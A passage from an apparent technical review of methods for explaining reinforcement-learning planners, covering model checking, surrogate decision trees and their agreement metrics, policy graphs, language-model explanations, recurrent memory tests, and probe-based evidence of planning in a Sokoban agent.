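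Removing the pending-order feature had no effect on either outcome. By the time the planner places its next order, the previous one has arrived and counts as the freshest stock. The feature must then be either zero or a copy of another feature, so ignoring it loses no information. Gross suggests instead that the planner has learned to infer what it needs from the stock.

By contrast, a good planner should benefit from knowing the weekday, because average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. Yet removing the weekday made running out slightly less likely, so the planner apparently uses it, but not well.

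In another test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The planner chose 14 in 11.8% of reachable states, but the probability of running out fell only from 2.9% to 2.87%. Gross concludes that the planner places these orders when it already has plenty of stock. It may also place them rarely. The chain includes every state the planner can reach, however unlikely, and one order size first appears after an average of about 400 million steps. The percentage of states in which the planner chooses an order therefore doesn't measure how often it places that order. The same applies to the sepsis finding that one feature ranked first in 93.4% of states, because some states may be much more common than others.

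### What the probabilities prove

A model check proves facts about one policy in one model. The 3.55% failure probability covers every possible 20-year history of the three bridges, including ones that a million trial runs might miss, but not situations that the model rules out. In the alternating world, a check would correctly show that Schedule never misses a worn machine, but this would no longer be true once wear stopped following the calendar.

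COOL-MC requires a finite list of actions, so the analyst has to divide continuous quantities such as doses into levels. It also requires the planner's action to depend only on the current observation, which excludes planners with memory unless the analyst adds the relevant history to the state.

Model size is often the main obstacle, because each additional feature multiplies the number of possible states. Using a laptop with 8 GB of memory, Gross and colleagues checked the obstacle-avoidance planner on an 11 × 11 grid in about 70 minutes. The check failed on a 12 × 12 grid, where the chain had about 3 million states. A larger computer would allow larger models, but a planner that reads camera images could have far more possible observations than any computer could list.

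The model's accuracy is the hardest limit to remove. Gross invented most of the bridges' deterioration rates, and Choudhary and colleagues warn against using their benchmark to guide the treatment of real patients. They also showed that a single modelling decision can change the results considerably. When they lowered the threshold for including a treatment in a state from 20 recorded uses to 5, the best possible survival probability rose from 0.88 to 0.96, while the survival probability under the doctors' own policy fell from 0.78 to 0.77.

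Choudhary and colleagues think the higher figure, 0.96, comes from rare treatments that by chance preceded good outcomes for a few patients. A model checker would not reveal this, because it would confirm the 0.96 as precisely as the 0.88.

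## Simple rules fitted to the planner, and predictions of its next action

Few planners come with a complete mathematical model of their environment. Without one, an analyst can still look for a short rule that predicts the planner's actions. If "repair when the machine is worn" predicts every action in episodes the analyst did not use to find the rule, it is a good candidate for an explanation. Researchers call a simple model fitted to imitate a policy a *surrogate*.

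### Fitting a surrogate

The analyst runs the planner for many episodes, records each observation with the action that followed, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to these records. The usual test is *agreement*, also called fidelity: the share of decisions in new episodes for which the surrogate and the planner choose the same action. Holding back whole episodes for this test is safer than holding back single records, because neighbouring records are often nearly identical and a surrogate could pass by memorising the ones it was fitted to.

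The most common surrogate is a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in an action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted trees to agents with 50 input features, using 100,000 recorded decisions, and tested them on another 20,000. The trees were too large for anyone to read as a rule. Each had about 1,800 questions when a decision could use at most 15 of them, and about 4,200 when the limit was 20.

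A much smaller tree should be enough for a planner that uses few features. If the planner's action depends on only k binary features, a tree with at most 2^k endpoints can reproduce it, however many other features the planner receives.

| Planner, independent world | Smallest tree with the best agreement | Best agreement | Agreement of the best constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | one question (*worn*) | 100% | 50% |
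| Noisy rule | one question (*worn*) | 80% | 50% |
| Schedule | one question (*odd period*) | 100% | 50% |
| Constant | no questions | 100% | 100% |
| Coin | no questions | 50% | 50% |
| Arbitrary | three questions (A, then B on each branch) | 100% | 50% |

Agreement measures how predictable a planner is, and a pointless mapping can be as predictable as a useful one. A small tree fitted to Arbitrary would show an analyst exactly what the planner does, but the analyst would still have to notice that A and B have nothing to do with wear.

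The software may also fail to find that tree. Most programs add one question at a time, choosing whichever most improves the predictions. No first question improves the predictions for Arbitrary, because A and B matter only in combination. A program that stops when no single question helps would report 50% agreement, the same as for Coin. Repeating one observation several times would distinguish Arbitrary from Coin.

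A planner that uses only one feature may still need a large tree if that feature has many values. The sepsis planner, for example, may follow its previous dose as a habit or use it as a label to look up the best treatment. A tree fitted to the previous dose alone would probably need only a few questions in the first case but could need hundreds in the second.

### The ceiling set by noise

A deterministic surrogate agrees with the planner most often if it always predicts the planner's most probable action. Its highest expected agreement in new episodes is therefore the average probability of that action, which is 80% for Noisy rule and 50% for Coin. A large enough tree can score higher on the records used to fit it, because it can memorise the planner's random choices. With 30 binary features, a tree could reproduce a log of Coin's actions almost perfectly and still predict only half of them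 in new episodes.

One way to allow for noise is to measure how often the planner chooses the same action when it is run again on the same input. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which fits a small imitator to a language-model agent, divides the imitator's score by the score the agent gets when its actions are sampled again. Both scores use *balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy for each action so that common actions don't dominate.

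In the repair task, two samples from Noisy rule for the same observation agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The one-question surrogate predicts the action correctly 80% of the time, so the ratio is 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18. It exceeds 1 because the surrogate always picks the more likely action, while the planner sometimes picks the other one. For Coin, any constant guess is right 50% of the time and two samples agree 50% of the time, so the ratio is 1. A ratio near 1 may therefore mean either that the surrogate has captured the planner's rule or that the planner has no rule.

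These ceilings apply only if the evaluator drew the planner's actions at random. If the log contains only the planner's most probable actions, the ceiling is 100% even for a barely trained network.

### The base-rate trap

Suppose a planner leaves the machine alone in 90% of periods, and a surrogate agrees with it 92% of the time. That sounds like a good fit, but a surrogate that never repaired would agree 90% of the time. The fitted one closes only a fifth of the remaining gap:

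(0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.2.

The planner might choose to repair in 100 of 1,000 decisions. A surrogate that predicted 30 of those repairs and added 10 false ones would make 80 errors. Its accuracy would be 92%, but it would miss 70 of the 100 decisions that most need explaining. Its balanced accuracy would be about 64%, compared with 50% for always predicting no repair.

If the planner is noisy, the ceiling should replace the 1 in the formula:

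(agreement − constant guess) / (ceiling − constant guess).

If noise prevented any rule from exceeding 92% agreement, the same surrogate would score 1, the best possible result. An agreement of 92% can therefore be poor or perfect, depending on the ceiling and the constant guess's agreement, which researchers often leave out. For Coin and Constant, these two numbers are equal, so the formula divides by zero. An undefined score is reasonable here because neither planner's actions depend on the input.

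### Letting the surrogate act

Agreement counts every decision equally, but some mistakes matter far more than others. Suppose the machine is worn in 1% of periods and an unrepaired machine breaks for good. A surrogate that never repairs agrees with Rule 99% of the time but loses the machine after about 100 periods on average. To catch this, the analyst has to let the surrogate make the decisions and measure its return. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a tree's commands with the original controller's on a balancing task and also tests whether the tree can maintain balance for 1,000 steps.

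Small errors can also accumulate, because one wrong action may lead to a state that the planner never visited, where the surrogate has no examples to follow. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that surrogates may be unreliable in new situations for this reason. The DAgger method reduces the problem by letting the surrogate act, recording what the planner would have done in each state the surrogate reaches, and adding these records to the training data.

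*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) argues that return is the wrong test for a surrogate trained to agree with a planner, because imitating the planner and performing well are different aims. It is right that a high return doesn't show agreement, since a surrogate that outperforms the planner must be acting differently. But a large difference in return, in either direction, is useful evidence that the surrogate has missed something important. A matching return is weaker evidence of agreement. In the independent world, for example, a surrogate that always repairs earns the same 0.5 as Arbitrary, although they agree only half the time.

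A surrogate can pass both tests and still rely on the wrong feature. In the alternating world, a tree that reads *odd period* appears to imitate Rule perfectly. DAgger does not help, because the surrogate's repairs never produce an unfamiliar state. The analyst still needs an intervention to expose the mistake.

### SILVER and ReShap

SILVER builds surrogates from Shapley values and was first developed for simple tasks with two actions. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended it to two Atari games, MsPacman (9 actions) and RoadRunner (18 actions). They trained agents with the algorithms DQN, PPO and A2C, and used a neural network to compress each screen into 16 numbers.

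Their program calculates the Shapley values of those 16 numbers for each sampled state and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For every pair of clusters, it picks a state about equally far from both centres and records the agent's action there. It then fits a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to these boundary states.

There are very few boundary states, one for each pair of clusters. Nine clusters give 36 states and 18 give 153, so the MsPacman surrogates learned from only 36 states out of 1,000 episodes. These states are also unusual by design, and a cluster does not necessarily correspond to one action.

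How often a simple model agreed with the agent was not a reliable guide to its return. A logistic regression agreed with the PPO agent in MsPacman 82.9% of the time but scored poorly when it played the game itself. A tree agreed with the DQN agent in RoadRunner only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than the agent. We can't tell how good 82.9% is without knowing how often the PPO agent chose its most common action.

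The follow-up, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), dropped the boundary states and fitted each surrogate to every state the agent visited in 1,000 episodes. Shapley values still describe the agent's decisions but no longer determine the training data. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
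|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the evidence is evenly split between left and right, the regression predicts 2, the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by giving each action its own score.

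In the last row, the tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and agreement a secondary one. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent. For someone who wants to explain it, a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is a poor description of what the agent does. (The percentages may also exaggerate the differences, because the DQN agent was one of the weaker ones and dividing by a small return inflates them.)

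The table omits the A2C agents in the two Atari games because each of them always chose the same action. The MsPacman agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the RoadRunner agent chose action 4 in all 278,159. A tree with no questions therefore had perfect agreement and the full return. Qian and colleagues rightly treat these results as uninformative about the surrogates, but they do show that the agents behaved exactly like Constant. The recordings were deterministic, so the underlying action probabilities may still have varied a little with the screen.

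Qian and colleagues also show only the first three levels of each tree in the paper, but they calculated the agreement and return in the table from the full trees. The shortened trees may predict the agents much less well, so a reader who relies on one needs an agreement score for that shortened tree.

### Policy graphs

A tree explains one decision at a time. An earlier paper, *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), summarises sequences of decisions with an *abstract policy graph*, which sorts states into groups and shows the probability of moving from each group to the next.

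The program first groups states by the action the planner takes. It then splits each group on the binary feature that makes the most difference to the expected return, and repeats this until no feature makes a difference above a set threshold. Finally, it counts the recorded transitions between groups. The features used in the splits are the "relevant" ones, and Topin and Veloso treat the planner as if it did not use the rest.

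The tests used simulated production tasks in which an agent has to make an item from components, some of which may also have to be made. With 15 features and a tenth of the possible states, the program correctly classified features as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With 80% of the states, it was correct 98.7% of the time. In deterministic tasks, the graph also correctly predicted the agent's actions many steps ahead. When components were used up at random, accuracy declined steadily with the number of steps ahead. The graphs stayed small as the number of states grew from 32 to about a billion.

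All the planners in these tests followed policies computed to be optimal, so the results do not show how the method handles a planner that ignores its inputs. Because the method uses expected return to decide when to split a group, it could misreport which features a planner uses. Arbitrary earns 1 when it repairs a worn machine and 0 when it repairs a sound one, so with a low enough threshold the program would split its "repair" group on *worn*, a feature that Arbitrary never reads. Rule earns 1 in every state, so the program would make no further splits and would not list *worn*. Topin and Veloso say that other criteria would work with their method.

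The transitions can still reveal a schedule. If we group states in the independent world only by action, Schedule always alternates between the "repair" and "leave alone" groups, while Rule moves to either group with probability 0.5. A planner whose actions follow a fixed cycle while its surroundings change at random is probably not responding to those surroundings.

### Asking a language model to explain the agent

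Some researchers have used language models to turn recorded behaviour into explanations a layperson can read. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, including one that did not try to rescue anyone.

The simulation has 20 rooms, some with injured victims and some with rubble that may hide more victims. An engineer clears the rubble and a medic treats the victims. The researchers programmed the agents by hand, so they knew the correct explanation for every action. Under the Rescue strategy, the agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them. Under Search, they explore every room first. Under Fixed, they ignore victims, rubble and unexplored rooms and follow a set route, much like Schedule.

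Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of the task and, in two of three conditions, evidence about the agent's general behaviour. In the first condition, the evidence was a *decision path*, which they produced by fitting a tree to the agent with DAgger and translating the questions and answers leading to the current action into text. In the second, it was a sample of the agent's past observations and actions. The third condition included no such evidence. A human expert graded GPT-4's explanations, typically 20 for each condition. The table shows the results for the Fixed agents.

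| Evidence given to GPT-4 | Identified the fixed route | Predicted the next action | Gave a correct reason for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 80% | 40% | 25% |
| Sample of observations and actions | 5% | 65% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 35% | 0% |

Only the decision path revealed that the Fixed agents ignored victims and rubble. A tree fitted to these agents is unlikely to include tests for either, and GPT-4 could apparently infer the agents' behavior from that omission. The surrogate tree therefore accounts for much of the result, and an analyst could have looked for the same omission in it.

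Without a decision path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were trying to rescue people. The researchers tested this with ambiguous situations, in which Search and Rescue agents take the same action now but different ones next. With no evidence about behaviour, GPT-4 identified the strategy in 70% of these cases when the agent was following Rescue and in none when it was following Search. With sampled actions, the figures were 60% and 0%. With decision paths, it was correct 90% of the time for both. The high scores for Rescue without decision paths are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 understood the agent's behaviour, because its default assumption happened to be correct. Newer models may make this mistake less often, and testing them on an agent like Fixed is an easy way to check.

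The table also shows that predicting an action is different from explaining it. GPT-4 inferred from the sampled actions that the Fixed agents moved north and south, and it could rule out moves into a wall. This was enough to predict 65% of next actions without inferring that the agents followed a set route. The decision path showed the strategy, but it contained only the rules behind the current action, which often didn't determine the next one.

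In a separate study, 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without help and then with an explanation. They were significantly more accurate with explanations based on decision paths than with explanations based on sampled actions, the raw text of the path, or no explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people given an expert's explanation. But participants did not find the path-based explanations significantly more helpful than those based on sampled actions. Some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy and still rated it at least as highly as the alternative. Participants also could not reliably spot false statements. Testing whether people can predict an agent therefore seems safer than asking whether they find an explanation convincing.

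### A pandemic planner that people can read

Another approach is to train a planner simple enough to need no surrogate. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) did this in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, a later part of the AI Economist project that produced the taxation planner. They simulated the COVID-19 pandemic in the United States, with one planner for each of the 50 states and Washington, D.C., and another for the federal government. Each state planner set the strictness of its public-health restrictions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the federal planner set the level of direct payments to citizens.

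Each state planner chooses level j with probability

π(j | o) = exp(Σ_k o_k W_kj + b_j) / Z,

where o_k is the value of feature k, W_kj is the weight that connects this feature to level j, b_j is the state's own leaning towards that level, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. All the states share the same weights, so one table of numbers describes how every state planner responds to its inputs.

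In the simulation, the trained planners raised the federal measure of social welfare by 4.7% compared with governments' actual policies. Trott and colleagues averaged the state planners' weights over ten training runs. More susceptible or infected people made strict levels more likely, and more recovered or vaccinated people made lenient levels more likely. The planners also shifted strongly towards leniency as time passed. Trott and colleagues point out that the date may be a less meaningful reason for a decision than the state of the epidemic, and suggest that a designer could discourage the planner from relying on it.

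The weights made this dependence on the calendar easy to find, but they are harder to interpret than they look. A positive weight does not by itself mean that a feature makes a level more likely. The slope of log π(j | o) with respect to feature k is

W_kj − Σ_l π(l | o) W_kl,

so what matters is how far the weight exceeds the average weight over all levels. Adding 5 to every level's weight for a feature would change no probability.

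Related features cause a bigger problem. In the alternating world, consider a planner of this type that repairs with probability σ(w₁ × *worn* + w₂ × *odd period* − 5). If w₁ and w₂ add up to 10, it repairs a worn machine 99.3% of the time and a sound one 0.7% of the time. Training in that world does not favor weights of 10 and 0, which make the planner resemble Rule, over weights of 0 and 10, which make it resemble Schedule.

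The pandemic simulation has several such relationships. Deaths are always 2% of the "recovered" group, which includes people who died. If both are counted in the same units, raising the weight on recoveries by 1 and lowering the weight on deaths by 50 changes nothing. The susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated groups always add up to the state's population, so a change in b_j can cancel the effect of adding the same amount to all four weights for a level. The planner's behaviour in the simulation therefore doesn't determine whether the weight on vaccinations is positive or negative, only how it compares with the others.

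The numbers of recovered and vaccinated people can only rise during an episode, and vaccinations follow a fixed daily rate from January 12, 2021. A planner that simply relaxed restrictions as the months passed could therefore have weights that make it seem to respond to recovery and vaccination. The trained planners did start strict and relax over time, but they may have been responding to the epidemic, following something close to a schedule, or both.

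Because the formula is explicit, anyone with the weights can calculate how the probabilities would change if the date moved by six months and the epidemic stayed the same. To test whether the epidemic data improved the outcome, a researcher could train state planners with only the date as input and compare the social welfare they achieve with that achieved by the originals.

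## Evidence from inside the network

Tests that change a planner's current input can give the wrong answer if the planner has memory, because it may observe its situation once, decide what to do, and then not respond to anything new. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses a simple task where this can happen, the passive T-maze. The agent sees a cue only at the first step, and that cue determines which way it should turn at the end of a corridor. Scrambling its observations halfway down the corridor may change nothing, even though its turn depends entirely on the cue it saw.

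### What the memory holds

Many planners with memory are *recurrent networks*. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, describe how they work. The network keeps a list of numbers, h_t, and chooses its action from them. At each step it also combines them with the features f_t of the latest observation to produce the next list:

h_{t+1} = δ(f_t, h_t).

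An early observation can therefore affect every later action.

Suppose the machine in the repair task stays either worn or sound for a whole ten-period episode, and the wear sensor works only in the first period. A planner that remembers the first reading can earn the full reward. From the second period on, its action has zero mutual information with the current observation, as Coin's does, but 1 bit with the whole history of observations. *Memory Lens* (2016) proposes a way to estimate, from recorded behaviour alone, how many bits of memory an agent's policy uses.

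An attribution method can cover the history if it treats each feature in each period as a separate input. Ten periods with four features give 40 inputs, which is too many to compute exact Shapley values. Replaying the episode with one early observation changed, or erasing the memory partway through, usually takes less computation. The table is based on the assumption that an erased memory has the same effect as a "sound" reading.

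| Planner | Change the current observation | Replay with a different first wear reading | Erase the memory mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the first reading | no change | all actions reverse | stops repairing a worn machine |
| Counts periods in its memory | no change | no change | starts its schedule again |
| Constant | no change | no change | no change |

Erasing the memory affects the second planner too, although its memory contains nothing about the machine. Only the replay shows that an observation matters. Koul and colleagues found similar differences among agents that play Atari games. They converted each agent's memory and observations into a small number of discrete states, such as three memory states and ten observations for a perfect Pong player. In some games the agents made no meaningful use of memory and just reacted to the screen, while in others they were open-loop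 controllers like Schedule, making no meaningful use of the screen.

*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (Fan and Obst, 2026) studies a simulated air-hockey defender that loses sight of the puck for 400 milliseconds. Erasing the defender's memory at the moment the puck vanished sharply reduced its saves. Erasing it while the puck was visible had no effect, presumably because the next few observations were enough to rebuild it. Fan and Obst also created pairs of shots that look identical when the puck vanishes but require different moves. A policy without memory responds to both in the same way, so it must miss at least one.

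However, the defender's memory may hold little more than the puck's recent motion, from which the network computes each move as it goes, without a stored plan. A hidden puck keeps sliding at nearly constant velocity, and a student network with a much simpler, purely linear memory defended just as well.

Swapping memories is more informative than erasing them because it leads to a specific prediction. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), researchers gave robot policies the history from an episode with the opposite target, while keeping the current input the same. With each policy, all 48 runs went to the other episode's target, and none succeeded at its own task. This would be very unlikely if the unfamiliar memory had merely disrupted the network.

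### Linear probes and their baselines

To find out what a memory contains, researchers often train a *linear probe*. This is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates internally. For each possible answer k, the probe learns a list of weights w_k and calculates a score from the activations g:

l_k = w_k · g.

A probe predicts the answer with the highest score. To look for a plan, researchers record the network's activations, let the agent continue, and train the probe to predict the later actions from the earlier activations, without changing the network.

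A probe's accurate predictions don't prove that the network has a plan. Activations usually retain much of the input, and the probe may be computing the answer from that. One check is to train the same type of probe on the raw input. Another is to train it on the activations of an untrained network, which can rearrange the input in ways that make the answer easier to compute.

Arbitrary, which repairs if exactly one of A and B is on, shows why both checks are necessary. A linear probe on the raw features can get at most three of the four combinations right, so this baseline can't exceed 75%. But if the features first pass through a layer of a few dozen random units, a linear probe can nearly always get all four right. A score of 100% on the trained network would therefore beat the first baseline by at least 25 points but would nearly always only match the second.

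More powerful probes need more precautions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses a decoder that predicts every step of an agent's plan at once, because one that predicted a step at a time could use its earlier predictions to construct a sensible route even if the agent had no plan.

### The Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence of an internal plan comes from Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the RAGEN-2 experiments. In this version, the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of it or a search program. After 250 million steps of training,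 the agent solved 97.3% of new puzzles.

The agent's network follows a design called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent layers. Each layer's memory is a grid with the same 8 × 8 layout as the puzzle and 32 numbers for every square. All three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Information passes between neighbouring squares at every tick.

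Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never", which was usually correct. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers for that square.

The table gives the range of second-layer F1 scores over the four directions. An F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of real cases that the probe finds, and its maximum is 1.

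| Prediction | Memory, one square | Raw input, one square | Memory, 3 × 3 squares | Raw input, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next approach | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Next push of a box | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

The raw-input baseline is rather weak. One square of the board contains no information about the walls and boxes elsewhere, whereas the memory for that square has collected information from its neighbours over many ticks. An untrained network of the same design would be a better baseline, because its memory would also collect some of this information. Bush and colleagues came closest to this comparison by training probes on versions of the agent saved during its first 50 million steps. The probes' scores rose mostly early in the agent's training, which suggests that the agent learned much of what the probes detected.

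The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The agent sometimes abandons a route. In one puzzle, its first route would have pushed a box into a corridor and cut off access to another box. The agent replaced it with a longer route within a few ticks.

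### Writing in a different plan

A network can contain information that it doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues changed the decoded plan to test whether the agent followed it. They added the probe's weights for an answer, w_k, to the numbers for a square. Their test puzzles had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

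| Layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors and 200 puzzles based on 25 handmade designs. Random vectors redirected the agent about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, so the success rates for the probe weights would be misleading without this control.

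In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test. They trained another agent of the same design and intervened at thousands of points in difficult standard puzzles. Writing a new direction for a box into the network had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. Many of the new directions would have trapped the box immediately, and the agent tended not to follow those. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked 82.5% of the time.

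For the agent's own movements, the corresponding figures were only 7.1% and 20.7%, although the probe predicted those movements fairly well (F1 score of 0.72). A probe can therefore be accurate even when the information it decodes has little influence on the next action.

### Extra computation before acting

If the agent builds its plan gradually, it should do better with more time before its first move. Bush and colleagues tested this by making the agent stand still for five steps, or 15 ticks, while its network kept running. This brought the decoded plan closer to what the agent later did. They also made 200 puzzles in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs. The agent solved none of them without the extra steps, but the vast majority with them. It could also solve puzzles of this type without extra time when the researchers wrote part of the right plan into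 its memory.

In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, giving the agent six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also sometimes took extra time on its own early in a puzzle by walking in a circle back to its starting square without touching a box, even though each step carried a small penalty. In a log, this would look like noise or a pointless habit.

Most of the circling, however, seems to give the network time to finish its plan. When a circle began, the decoded plan's F1 score averaged 0.51, compared with 0.68 at similar moments in other episodes, and it then improved 60% faster per step. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about three-quarters of the early circles.

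### How the network builds the plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the plan without using a probe. The three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In one of these *path channels*, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right.

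Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier computation reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not account for the difference.

Editing the channels for box movement redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier probes had. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked 53.2% of the time, up from 20.7% with the probes. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They add that the agent's planned path affects its actions only when it isn't pushing a box. This probably explains why Bush and colleagues had much more success changing the agent's route, since their puzzles began with a walk to a distant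 group of boxes.

The network's weights show how the plan develops. The input first activates short pieces of path beside the boxes and targets. The weights then extend each piece one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two directions are active on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different random seeds.

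It is debatable whether this counts as search. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value, and tentatively concluded that the agent doesn't do this. The 2025 study did find competing routes, but the agent generally follows the one that connects first, not the one with the highest calculated return. The distinction hardly matters for the question of input use, because either way the agent's moves come from a route that its network computed from the board.

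### Plans that a probe would miss

A probe can detect only what researchers train it to predict. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these did only slightly better than probes on the raw input. The agent seems to store its plan as directions attached to squares, not as a list of moves, so someone who tried only these probes might have concluded that it had no plan. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, probes found little sign of the original concept in a similar agent, but they worked better once the researchers limited the concept to the next 16 steps.

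Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, had the same difficulty with automated researchers. They gave teams of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the main research question, but no web access. Their own system recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings into which they had divided Bush and colleagues' paper. It was better at finding concepts than at using them for interventions, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe for early on. (The language models behind these systems may have seen the original paper in training, so the results could overstate what they would find in an unfamiliar network.)

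The evidence also comes from few agents, nearly all of which play Sokoban. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in two other sizes of DRC and in a 24-layer network with no memory between moves. All of these networks keep an internal grid that matches the puzzle, so researchers know where to look for a plan. A treatment planner that takes 47 measurements as input has no such grid, so any plan it had could be much harder to find.

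A planner can also perform well without having a plan. In the independent world, Rule earns the full reward even though the next period's wear is random, so nothing in its network could predict its next action better than chance. In the alternating world, a probe on the network could predict the next action of Rule or Schedule perfectly, but so could a probe on the raw input, because *odd period* determines that action. For planners this simple, changing the wear reading is easier and more informative than looking inside the network.
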